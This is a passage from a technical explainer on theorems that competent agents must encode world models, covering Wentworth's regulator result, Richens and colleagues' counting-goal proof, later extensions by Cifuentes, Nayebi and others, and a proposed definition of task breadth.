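In a comment on the post, a reader summarised the richness condition as requiring every aspect of $S$ to matter for performance. Wentworth replied that this wasn't enough, because every change in $S$ had to change the best strategy. Suppose callers ask only whether the number is odd or even, but the prize is £20 when the number is above two and £10 otherwise. Whether the number is above two affects how much the clerk can win but not which answer is best, so the note still needs only one bit.

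If the clerk may take a fixed £15 instead of answering, the clerk should answer when the number is above two and otherwise take the money, so the note now needs the second bit. Yamin and colleagues similarly find that a memory must retain more information to predict the value of each available action than to support good choices.

### Applying the theorem to neural networks

Readers of the post soon applied it to neural networks. In their version, the training data are $X$, the network's weights are $M$, and a new input to the trained network is $Y$. The network can't look back at its training data, so whatever it needs from them must be in the weights. One reader concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments, but doubted that any training set would be varied enough to make every difference in the posterior matter. The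 more cautious form of the claim was that a network stores information about the world to the extent that its training has made that information useful.

Wentworth broadly agreed, but thought each type of network would need careful work to identify which parts correspond to the theorem's variables. Trained networks also don't play optimally, and their weights aren't guaranteed to contain as little information as possible. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect networks to retain what a varied training set tests, but it doesn't show that any particular network's weights amount to a posterior.

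### What the summary contains

In *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth says his result shows that the regulator's internal structure "includes an explicit Bayesian world model". This claim is too strong, for two reasons.

The theorem assumes that the regulator has a separate part that receives $X$ and passes a summary to the part that acts. Wentworth acknowledges this in his own summary and says that the theorem then justifies calling the first part the model. The theorem gives no reason to expect this division in a regulator that no one has already described in those terms.

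The note also only labels the posterior, without giving its probabilities. Suppose the gardener writes "A" after one barometer reading and "B" after another. In one town, "A" might mean a 0.6 chance of frost and "B" a 0.7 chance, while in another they might mean 0.2 and 0.9. The notes would be identical, so nobody could recover the probabilities from them alone. *Natural Abstraction* makes this objection and locates the missing probabilities in the policy, since which beds the gardener covers after an "A" depends on what "A" implies about frost. The note and the policy together determine the posterior, so it is reasonable to attribute the model to the agent as a whole.

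Even then, it is a model of only the system's state. The gardener's note records whether frost is coming, not how well a cover protects the plants. The cover's effectiveness is part of the rule $P(Z \mid R, S, Y)$, which is fixed for each game and which an optimal policy already takes into account. The note isn't a world model by Richens and colleagues' standard, because it doesn't predict the effects of the gardener's actions.

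Mathematically, $S$ can be a fact about how the environment responds to actions, such as the chance that a cover fails. If the gardener had to learn that chance from early trials, the note would need to carry a posterior over it, provided that some later task depended on how reliable the covers were. In the corridor with five positions, $S$ could be the pair of probabilities $p_L$ and $p_R$. The games would then have to include some in which the best direction depends on those probabilities, such as reaching an end and returning at once.

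## Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues constructed goals for every transition probability in an environment, such that the best first action depends on that probability. They proved that if an agent does well enough at goals with enough steps, anyone who can set its goals and watch its first actions can estimate these probabilities to within a stated error.

### The environment and the agent

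The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process, which is an environment with states, actions and transition probabilities but no built-in reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the exact state. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. They also never change, which rules out an environment where a door sticks more every winter.

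The agent must also have some chance of getting from any state to any other. A house with an irreplaceable vase doesn't meet this condition, because once a robot has smashed the vase, no sequence of actions can make it whole again.

The agent's policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t; \psi)$, determines its action $a_t$ at time $t$ from its goal $\psi$ and the history $h_t$, which is everything that has happened so far. The policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action. Cifuentes and Nayebi later removed this restriction.

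### A language for goals

Richens and colleagues write goals in a simple part of linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events. A basic goal combines a set of acceptable states and actions with one of three times. "Now" means the current step, "next" means the step after it, and "eventually" means any time from now on.

Basic goals can form a sequence. For example, a robot may have to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher in the next step. If it reaches the kitchen and does something else first, it has failed and can't leave and come back to try again. The goal depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence, which is two here.

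An either-or goal consists of several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which gives two sequences of depth three. The depth of an either-or goal is the depth of its longest sequence, and $\Psi_n$ is the set of all goals with a depth of at most $n$.

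Either-or goals can also express counting. "The door opens exactly once in two pushes" means that it opens only on the first push or only on the second. These goals grow quickly with the number of pushes. Ten pushes can turn out in 1,024 ways and 50 pushes in more than a quadrillion, and the proof uses goals that list all of them. Cifuentes later found a proof that needs only two sequences per goal.

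### The competence condition and the error bound

The agent must have a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on every goal of depth up to $n$:

$$V_\pi(\psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,V^*(\psi) \quad \text{for every } \psi \in \Psi_n$$

Here $V_\pi(\psi)$ is the agent's chance of achieving the goal $\psi$ from its starting state, and $V^*(\psi)$ is the highest chance any policy could have from that state. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must achieve every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would.

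The theorem is that the policy of any such agent, with $n$ greater than 1, determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, and that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound is loosest for a transition that happens half the time and shrinks to zero for one that always or never happens. For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, it allows the following errors:

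| Goal depth $n$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 401 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate must lie between about 0.23 and 0.37. The error shrinks with the square root of the depth, so halving it takes about four times the depth.

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probability to within 0.1, provided it achieves that much on every goal of depth up to 401. That condition is demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal deterministic policy that responds only to the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

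### How one choice reveals a probability

Suppose a household robot is standing at a shut bedroom door, and $p$ is the chance that one push opens it. Someone gives the robot this odd instruction:

- *Either* raise your left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $r$ times,
- *or* raise your right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $r$ times.

After a push that works, the robot shuts the door and tries again. Raising an arm doesn't affect the door, but it commits the robot to one half of the instruction. If the robot raises its left arm and the door then opens more than $r$ times, it has failed. Nayebi calls these first actions "markers".

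The proof first shows that the best chance of success at each half depends only on $p$. Every push counts, so the robot can't discard unlucky ones, and each push works with probability $p$ whatever happened before. The robot can only choose how it gets back into position between pushes. Since it can reach any state from any other and has no deadline, it can keep trying until it gets there. With a deadline, its chances would also depend on how quickly it could get back.

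Richens and colleagues make this rigorous by imagining an extra action that instantly returns the robot to the shut door. An extra option can't reduce the best possible chance of success. With this one, the best chance of producing a particular pattern of $r$ openings in $m$ pushes is $p^r(1-p)^{m-r}$. A robot without the extra action can achieve the same chance by walking back, so walking back is optimal.

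The number of openings $X$ therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin:

$$P(X = r) = \binom{m}{r}\, p^r (1-p)^{m-r}$$

The robot's best chance is $P(X \le r)$ if it raises its left arm and $P(X > r)$ if it raises its right. If the true value of $p$ is 0.3 and there are ten pushes, the chances are:

| $r$ | At most $r$ openings | More than $r$ openings | Better arm to raise |
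|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An observer repeats the instruction with $r$ set to 0, 1, 2 and so on, and watches which arm goes up. The robot switches from right to left at $r = 3$. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3, which is exactly right. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average, $mp$, so the estimate is off by at most $1/m$. Knowing only that a perfect robot switched at 3, an observer could conclude that $p$ was between about 0.26 and 0.36.

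A goal with $m$ pushes has depth $n = 2m + 1$, because each push takes two sub-goals (eventually push the shut door, then next find it open or still shut) and the marker adds one more. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, and 50 pushes make one of depth 101.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong place. At $r = 2$, raising the left arm gives a 0.38 chance of success when 0.62 was available, which is a failure rate of 38%. A robot with a maximum failure rate of 10% can't make this mistake, but if one with a maximum of 40% does, the observer would estimate $p$ as 0.2.

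To bound such errors, call the switching point $r^*$. The robot chose "at most $r^*$", and one step earlier it chose "more than $r^* - 1$", which is the same as "at least $r^*$". Neither choice can have been much worse than its alternative, so

$$P(X \le r^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \ge r^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

For a perfect agent the right-hand sides are 1/2, which makes $r^*$ a median. For $\delta = 0.1$ they are about 0.47, so $r^*$ can be only slightly off-centre. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that $X$ is at least $t$ standard deviations above its average is at most $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same bound holds for values below the average. Together with the two conditions, this implies that $r^*$ is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average, $mp$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$, and dividing by $m$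 gives the bound in the theorem.

The bound is loose here because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution. With 50 pushes and $p = 0.3$, any robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 has to switch at exactly 15. The estimate is then exactly 0.3, although the theorem guarantees only that it will be within 0.07. Richens and colleagues also show that when the failure rate is small and the depth is large, one part of the error shrinks like $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ and another like $1/n$. For a nearly perfect agent, doubling the depth therefore roughly halves the error. Lu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the general bound is much larger than the actual error, especially at small depths.

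To recover the whole environment, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 such combinations. For each one, the observer can find the switch among 50 pushes in about six questions by halving the range each time, so about 12,000 first moves would be enough. The observer can ignore everything the agent does after its first move. Cifuentes discusses a version of the proof in which the agent moves at random after that point, and remarks that the only reasoning is in the first step.

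The observer needs to know that the agent is competent. A robot that raised its arms by an arbitrary rule would also produce a switching point, but the resulting estimate would be meaningless.

Few people would give a robot such an instruction, and Harwood and colleagues complain that this class of goals "feels unnatural". But the proof uses only these arm-raising goals, so it doesn't require the agent to be competent at every goal in $\Psi_n$.

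### Goals about the very next state

The paper's second theorem concerns myopic goals, which depend only on the next state. Suppose the robot can push, pull or kick the door, and its goal is to have the door open at the next step. A perfect robot takes the action most likely to work. If it pushes, an observer learns only that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling or kicking. The robot could push whether all three actions work 1% of the time or 99% of the time.

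The general proof, which Richens and colleagues give in an appendix, extends this idea to every myopic goal at once. To be perfect at all of them, an agent needs only a table that lists the action most likely to succeed for each state it might be in and each set of states it might have to reach next. Any such table is also perfect in an environment where all actions have the same effects, because every action is then equally good for every myopic goal. Any given transition in that environment could have any probability from 0 to 1, so knowing the agent's entire policy doesn't narrow the probability down at all.

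A perfect myopic agent still gives some information about its environment, because its table contains comparisons between actions. An observer who sees the robot push instead of kick can rule out every environment in which kicking works better. With 20 states, the table covers about 21 million tasks, each a combination of a starting state and a set of target states. But an agent could be perfect at all of them, and an observer still could not estimate even one transition probability roughly from its choices.

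Arm-raising goals can bound $p$, the chance that a push works, where myopic goals cannot, even if the robot pushes only once. Suppose the robot must either raise its left arm and have the push fail, or raise its right arm and have the push work. Its choice shows whether $p$ is above or below 1/2, and the goal has only three sub-goals. This works because the robot must compare the chance that the push works with the chance that it fails, and these add up to 1, whereas a myopic goal only makes it compare one action with another. Comparing success with failure requires at least two steps, one to raise an arm and one to push, but a myopic goal allows only one action before the outcome counts.

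More pushes then provide more thresholds. Changing $r$ moves the break-even point, as changing the cost of covering the bed did for the gardener.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, using ten agents for each length and a different walk for each agent.

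The procedure used was simpler than the one in the proof and has weaker guarantees. It asks the agent to choose between aiming for a run of successes and aiming for a run of failures. If a push works with probability 0.3, say, then three failures in a row (0.34) are more likely than one success, but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. If the agent chooses accordingly, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32, and longer runs narrow the range.

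The table below gives the average error of the recovered probabilities for agents with three amounts of experience.

| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Giving the agent more experience made the recovered model much more accurate. Asking the same agent deeper questions helped at first but then hardly at all, presumably because most of the remaining error came from what the agent had learned.

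To compare the results with the theorem, the researchers measured how deep goals could get before an agent's average failure rate rose above a fixed level. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem.

However, the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. At every depth and every level of experience, they had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, which makes the bound useless. Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.45 but the agent estimates it at 0.51. If the agent has to choose between 100 successes in a row and 100 failures in a row, it will choose the successes, which are only about two billionths as likely as the failures. So when a goal requires a long run, a modest error in one estimate can make the agent fail completely. The experiment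 suggests that a low average failure rate is enough in practice, and Nayebi has since proved a theorem of that kind.

The experiment is weaker evidence that competence produces a world model, because these agents already planned with an explicit model they had learned from experience. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices and had no access to that model, so its success shows that the procedure works, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

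*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses that gap with model-free agents, which learn what actions lead to reward without an explicit model of the environment. In one experiment, such an agent learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to just four target positions. The researchers extracted a model from the agent that was accurate enough to train nearly optimal policies for other tasks.

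### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from an environment and a policy. Their procedure infers the environment from a policy and its goals.

The paper allows that the agent may not plan with the model its policy encodes, and it makes no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem covers only agents that can see the whole state of their environment, and the paper leaves open what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts.

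The procedure may also underestimate how good an agent's world model is. A robot might have an excellent model of the house but plan so badly that it fails many goals, and its choices would then reveal little about the model. Probing its internal activations might reveal more than watching its behaviour.

A variant of the theorem assumes that the agent does well by the standard of its own world model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the truth about the world, with the same error bound. But because this variant assumes that the agent has a model, it can't be used to show that agents need one.

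A summary for general readers, published with the paper under its earlier title, *General agents need world models*, overstates what the theorems prove. It claims that "there is no capability without understanding" and that agents can't do things unless they learn an accurate model of the task. But the paper's second theorem describes an agent that performs millions of tasks perfectly even though none of the probabilities in such a model can be determined from its policy.

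## What counts as breadth

Goals about the very next state don't reveal any transition probabilities, however many of them an agent masters, while a few dozen arm-raising goals reveal one quite precisely. So a large number of goals can't be all the theorems require, and their wording doesn't make clear what they do require. Richens and colleagues require a "sufficiently diverse" set of goals, and Wentworth requires a "sufficiently rich" set of games. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to partly hidden environments that an observer can reset, and again require a "sufficiently rich class of goals". Breadth could mean any of four properties, and a set of tasks can have some without the others. The set might contain many goals, its goals might be deep, an evaluation might give real weight to varied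 goals, or the goals might depend on many different transition probabilities.

### A million goals for one behaviour

Suppose a house has 20 possible states, each reachable from every other, and each instruction names one or more of them and asks the robot to bring about any one of those eventually. There are 1,048,575 such instructions. A robot that moves at random will carry out all of them, because it has no deadline and will eventually reach every state. It would do equally well in any other such house with the same actions, so its policy contains no information about the house it is in. A robot that isn't allowed to randomise can do as well by repeating a long enough fixed list of moves.

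Making the goals deeper doesn't make a world model necessary. An instruction could list a hundred stops in order, starting with the kitchen, the bedroom and the hall, and the robot could still succeed by wandering. The arm-raising goals are different because the robot can raise the wrong arm and can't undo it. A deadline would have a similar effect on ordinary errands, since the best route would then depend on how often each move works.

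Depth isn't always necessary either. Suppose the robot's goal is to have either an open door or a winning lottery ticket at the next step. With tickets at many known odds, like Nayebi's lotteries, an observer could measure the door's probability using only myopic goals. This doesn't contradict the theorem about myopic goals, which concerns an observer who knows none of the probabilities in advance. In the main theorem, repeated pushes serve the same purpose as the tickets.

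### Fewer and simpler goals

The arm-raising goals that Richens and colleagues use in their proof are a tiny part of the class their theorem covers. A house with 20 states and five actions has 100,000 arm-raising goals if each goal involves 50 pushes.

The full class is far larger. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth $n$ grows like $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. For the same house, the number of goals of depth two would take more than $10^{59}$ digits to write out. Nearly all of them are either-or goals that join enormous numbers of sequences. If a goal may join only two sequences, the growth is singly exponential, like $2^{2n|S||A|}$, and the number at depth two has about 120 digits.

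Cifuentes proves that competence at this smaller class is enough. His goals replace counting with unbroken runs:

- *Either* raise your left arm, then push the door $r$ times and have it open every time,
- *or* raise your right arm, then push the door ten times and have it stay shut every time.

If a push works with probability $p$, the best chance of success is $p^r$ with the left arm and $(1-p)^{10}$ with the right. When $p$ is 0.3, the probability is 0.028 for ten failures in a row, 0.09 for two successes and 0.027 for three. A perfect robot therefore raises its left arm when $r$ is 2 and its right arm when $r$ is 3. An observer who sees both choices can conclude that $p$ is between about 0.245 and 0.302. That is at least as precise as the result from counting openings in ten pushes, and each goal joins two sequences instead of the 1,024 in a counting goal.

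In general, the robot prefers the run of successes when

$$\frac{r}{n} \le \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log p},$$

where $n$ is the length of the run of failures. If $p$ is at most 1/2, trying each $r$ from 0 to $n$ locates the right-hand side to within $1/n$, and from that the observer can work out $p$. (If $p$ is larger, the observer swaps successes and failures.) The error is of order $\log n / n$, which eventually shrinks faster than the original bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The gain in precision is slow to arrive, though. For a perfect agent and a transition that happens half the time, Cifuentes's bound is 0.09 with runs of 100 pushes, while the original theorem gives 0.05 for the same number of pushes. At 1,000 pushes the bounds are about equal.

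These goals are simpler to state than the counting goals but much harder to achieve. The better arm of a counting goal always gives at least an even chance of success, whereas with runs of 100 pushes and $p = 0.3$, a perfect robot near its switching point would succeed about three times in ten quadrillion attempts. The failure rate is still well defined because it compares the robot with the best possible policy, but nobody could measure it by letting the robot try. Using fewer sequences therefore doesn't make the premise easier to satisfy in every respect.

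Cifuentes's other extension allows the agent to randomise, but it requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise succeeds at the counting goals half the time, whatever $p$ is. Since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, the robot's failure rate is never above 50%, yet its choices give no information about $p$. A deterministic robot can't hedge like this, which is why the original theorem lets us extract a model even from an agent with a failure rate of 90%.

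When the maximum failure rate is below one half, the observer repeats each question and notes which arm the robot raises more often. If a robot with a maximum failure rate of 20% raised the better arm no more than half the time, it would succeed no more than half the time, so the better arm's chance of success could be at most 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Whenever the better arm's chance is higher than that, the robot must favour it. In the example with ten pushes and $p = 0.3$, the better arm's chance is 0.85 at $r = 1$, 0.62 at $r = 2$ and 0.65 at $r = 3$. The robot must favour the right arm at $r = 1$ and the left arm at $r = 3$, but may favour either at $r = 2$, so the observer's estimate is either 0.2 or 0.3. The error still falls to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of pushes $n$ grows. Cifuentes proves this for the counting goals, and his result about two alternatives covers only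 deterministic agents.

### How much weight the evaluation gives each goal

All of these results assume that the agent meets the standard on every goal in the class. Real evaluations usually report an average, and the trained agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues had low average failure rates while failing some goals completely. Nayebi proves that an average can be enough, starting from a lemma about a single bet. Suppose an agent chooses between two options with chances of success $u_L$ and $u_R$, and picks the worse one with probability $w$. Its failure rate is

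$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{|u_L - u_R|}{\max(u_L, u_R)}.$$

If the arms offer chances of 0.85 and 0.15, an agent with a failure rate of 10% chooses the wrong one at most 12% of the time. If they offer 0.52 and 0.48, an agent could choose the wrong one every time and still have a failure rate below 8%. A low failure rate therefore constrains the agent's choices only on bets where one arm is clearly better. Nayebi measures how clear the difference is by the margin, the distance of the two chances from 1/2, which is 0.35 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

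He then takes the counting goals with $n$ pushes, for every transition and every threshold, and assumes only that the average failure rate over all of them is at most $\bar\delta$. To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up how often the agent chooses "more than $r$ openings" across the thresholds, subtracts one half and divides by $n$. For any margin $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2, the average error of these estimates is at most

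$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} \;+\; \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The first term covers the error from thresholds where the bet is nearly even, and the second covers the error from wrong choices at other thresholds. With a margin of 1/4, an average failure rate of 1% and 1,000 pushes, the first two terms add up to 0.07. With 10,000 pushes, they add up to 0.03.

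More pushes can't reduce the second term. Under the worst-case assumption, enough depth makes the estimate as accurate as anyone likes. But an agent with an average failure rate of 1% might be completely wrong about roughly one door in a hundred, and asking it harder questions about that door wouldn't help. A low average failure rate therefore guarantees only that the model is good on average.

The number of diagnostic goals doesn't appear in the bound, as Nayebi points out, but their share of the evaluation matters a great deal. Suppose a robot's owner scores it on 10,000 errands, of which 100 are diagnostic because they depend on transition probabilities, and the rest can be done by wandering. The robot could fail all 100 and have an average failure rate of 1%. If there were twice as many diagnostic errands, failing them all would raise the average to about 2%, but only because their share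 of the evaluation would have roughly doubled.

Nayebi also has to exclude evaluations where the same answer is nearly always right. If every door in the house opens easily, and the only question is whether a given door will open at least once in ten pushes, a robot that always answers yes will score almost perfectly. He therefore requires each of the two answers to be clearly right in a reasonable share of cases.

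The same approach leads to Nayebi's result about memory when part of the environment is hidden. Each test is now a bet on what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions. Two histories conflict on a test if the right bet is "yes" after one and "no" after the other, each by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The general bound is

$$\bar\delta \;\ge\; q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

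where $\bar\delta$ is the average failure rate over pairs of histories and $q$ is how often the evaluation draws a pair and a test that conflict while the agent's memory is the same for both. With a margin of 0.3, an agent with an average failure rate of 1% can confuse such histories in at most 2.7% of draws.

Here too, the guarantee is weaker for whatever the evaluation rarely tests. Suppose 90% of a warehouse robot's tests concern shelves and 10% concern lifts. With the same margin and failure rate, the robot can confuse conflicting histories in at most 3% of the shelf tests but in up to 27% of the lift tests. It might perform excellently overall and still remember very little about the lifts.

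### Competence at some effects only

A robot that is bad at using lifts can still know a lot about shelves. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem for agents that are competent in some areas but not others. An intent is the result that an action is supposed to have in a given state. For "pick up the red block", the intent is that the block ends up in the gripper. If the actual result is close enough to the intended one, the action is an affordance in that state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to it but not when the hand is across the room.

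The agent in the theorem must plan well with its affordances, but it may sometimes fail. On any given task, the probability that its chance of success falls short of the best possible by more than $\zeta$ is below $\delta$. The shortfall is the difference between the two chances, not a fraction of the best one. By the theorem, a deterministic agent of this kind encodes a partial world model, which covers only the results of afforded actions.

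The proof uses the counting goals again, but because the agent sometimes fails, the observer can't trust the first switch from one arm to the other. Instead, the observer picks the switching point that disagrees with the fewest of the agent's answers. If each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, a point far from the true one is very unlikely to fit best. For example, suppose each goal involves 100 attempts, the allowed shortfall is 0.1 and the agent exceeds it on at most 1% of tasks. The estimate for any afforded action then has at most a 1% chance of being off by more than 0.085.

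The theorem assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, so that correct answers outnumber mistakes. This is hard to accept, because a robot that believes a block is more slippery than it is will probably make the same mistake at several neighbouring thresholds. The observer's estimate will then reproduce the robot's error.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether a partial model is useful. A language model predicted the results of a simulated robot's actions while a search procedure looked for a way to bring three blocks together. When the search considered only actions the language model had first listed as possible, the robot finished in an average of five steps. When it considered every action, the robot did not finish within ten steps. This suggests that a partial model may be enough for such a task, though it doesn't show that the task requires one.

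The theorem limits which transitions the agent must know about, but it still requires competence at deep goals involving those transitions. Lu and colleagues similarly give guarantees one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. So breadth can't be a single quantity. An agent's tasks may be broad only with respect to blocks within reach.

### Writing the goal into the state

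The number of tasks also depends on how we describe the agent. If a robot can follow ten thousand instructions, we can count each one as a task. But we could also write the current instruction on a card attached to the robot and count a single permanent task, which is to follow the instruction on the card.

*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) sets out this construction formally. Each state of the new environment is a pair $(s, g)$ of an ordinary state and a goal. An action changes $s$ with the usual probabilities and leaves $g$ unchanged, and one reward function covers every pair. A policy that is optimal in the new environment is also optimal for the original goals, so engineers can train goal-conditioned agents with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. For goals with several steps, the state must also record how many steps the agent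 has completed.

If breadth meant the number of tasks, the argument from breadth would have a serious problem. The same robot, behaving in the same way, would have ten thousand tasks under one description and one task under another, so whether it needed a world model would depend on how we described it.

But calling the card part of the state doesn't change how the best action depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose a card offers a robot the choice between "at most three openings in ten pushes" and "more than three". Whether we call the card a goal or part of the state, the robot should raise its left arm if $p$ is 0.3 and its right arm if $p$ is 0.5, and an observer can still recover $p$ by swapping the cards. The redescription doesn't make the thermostat with a dial more sophisticated either. The dial's position becomes part of the state, but the best action still depends only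 on whether the reading is below the mark.

The redescription does affect what it means to do well. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), which uses the same construction, defines the agent's overall score as an average over goals drawn from a fixed distribution. A robot can come very close to the best possible score while failing completely at a goal that rarely comes up. Doing nearly perfectly on the single task is an average-case condition, like Nayebi's, and doesn't imply a low failure rate on every goal. Richens and colleagues' theorem also can't be applied directly to the new environment, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the robot can't change its card.

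An optimal policy for a single task can still carry information about the environment. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, where every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They prove that a deterministic policy that is optimal for any given non-constant reward carries exactly $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, or about 46 bits for 20 states and five actions.

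This formula can't be applied to the robot with cards by counting each pair of state and card as a new state. The formula requires the transition probabilities for different cards to be independent, but the house works the same way whatever the card says. Ten cards that agree on the best action in every state together convey 46 bits, not 464. A new card adds information only if an observer can learn something from its best actions that couldn't be learned from the other cards.

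### A definition of breadth

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests how to make this precise by looking at which models are ruled out. It calls a model value equivalent to the true one if both give an agent the same results when it evaluates a given set of policies with a given set of value functions, which assign a worth to each state. Adding policies or value functions can rule out models but never bring any back, and with enough of them only the true model remains.

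We can define the breadth of a set of tasks in a similar way, with competence in place of evaluation. We fix the tasks, their weights and the highest failure rate that counts as competent. The tasks *resolve* a transition probability to within $\varepsilon$ if no single policy is competent in both of two environments where that probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. Their breadth is then a list of the transition probabilities they resolve and how finely they resolve each one.

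If the tasks resolve a probability to within $\varepsilon$, an observer can recover it to that precision from any competent agent's policy. The observer lists every environment in which the policy would be competent. The true environment is on the list, and the others differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ in that probability, so the observer can use the value from any of them as an estimate. If the tasks don't resolve the probability to within $\varepsilon$, some policy is competent in two environments whose values for it differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The observer can't tell from the policy which of the two the agent is in, so any estimate based on it will be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in at least one of them.

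For perfect agents in the house with 20 states and five actions, the definition gives the following results.

| Tasks | Number of goals | What they resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one of a given set of states eventually | About 1 million | Nothing |
| Be in one of a given set of states at the next step | About 1 million | Nothing |
| Choose between success and failure on one push, for every transition | 2,000 | All 2,000 probabilities, to within 0.5 |
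| Count the openings in 50 pushes of one door | 50 | One probability, to within about 0.02 |

The definition refers only to policies, environments, weights and a standard of competence, so writing the goal into the state doesn't change what counts as breadth. It also shows that the argument from breadth to a world model is short. Most of each theorem's proof shows that a set of goals someone can describe, such as the counting goals, has the required breadth.

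Whether a set of tasks is broad also depends on which environments the observer considers possible. *The Value Equivalence Principle* notes that starting from a smaller set of candidate models leaves fewer that fit. If the observer already knows that a door opens on either 30% or 70% of pushes, one goal with a single push is enough to tell which. If the door could open with any probability, the same goal shows only whether that probability is above or below one half.

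## Breadth over environments instead of goals

An agent with only one task can still face a lot of variety, because its environment can change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent with one decision to make and one measure of success. They prove that if the agent's decisions stay good under a large enough set of changes to the environment, an observer can recover a causal model from those decisions. A causal model states which variables directly affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict the effects of intervening to change one of them.

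### One decision in a changing greenhouse

Each evening a gardener decides whether to cover seedlings in a greenhouse, without knowing whether the vent is open or whether the air inside will freeze overnight. The vent is open on a quarter of nights, and the chance of frost is 0.7 when it is open and 0.1 when it is shut. Covering the seedlings on a night without frost costs £10, and so does leaving them uncovered in a frost.

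Richens and Everitt represent an environment like this as a causal Bayesian network. The network consists of a graph, here a single arrow from the vent to frost, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The environment changes through local interventions, which replace the value of a variable with one that depends only on the old value. Someone might wedge the vent open, run a heater that rules out frost, or rewire the vent so that it opens when it would have shut and vice versa. These interventions can be defined without knowing which way the arrows point, so the theorem doesn't assume that anyone knows the graph beforehand. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one of several interventions is chosen at random.

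The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine its payoff. Covering the seedlings doesn't change whether the air freezes.
2. No single policy is best whatever the probabilities are.
3. The variables include every common cause of any two of them.
4. Under every mixture of local interventions, the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible by at most $\delta$.

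Here $\delta$ is an amount, such as £1 a night, whereas the failure rate of a goal-conditioned agent is a fraction. The agent knows which mixture applies.

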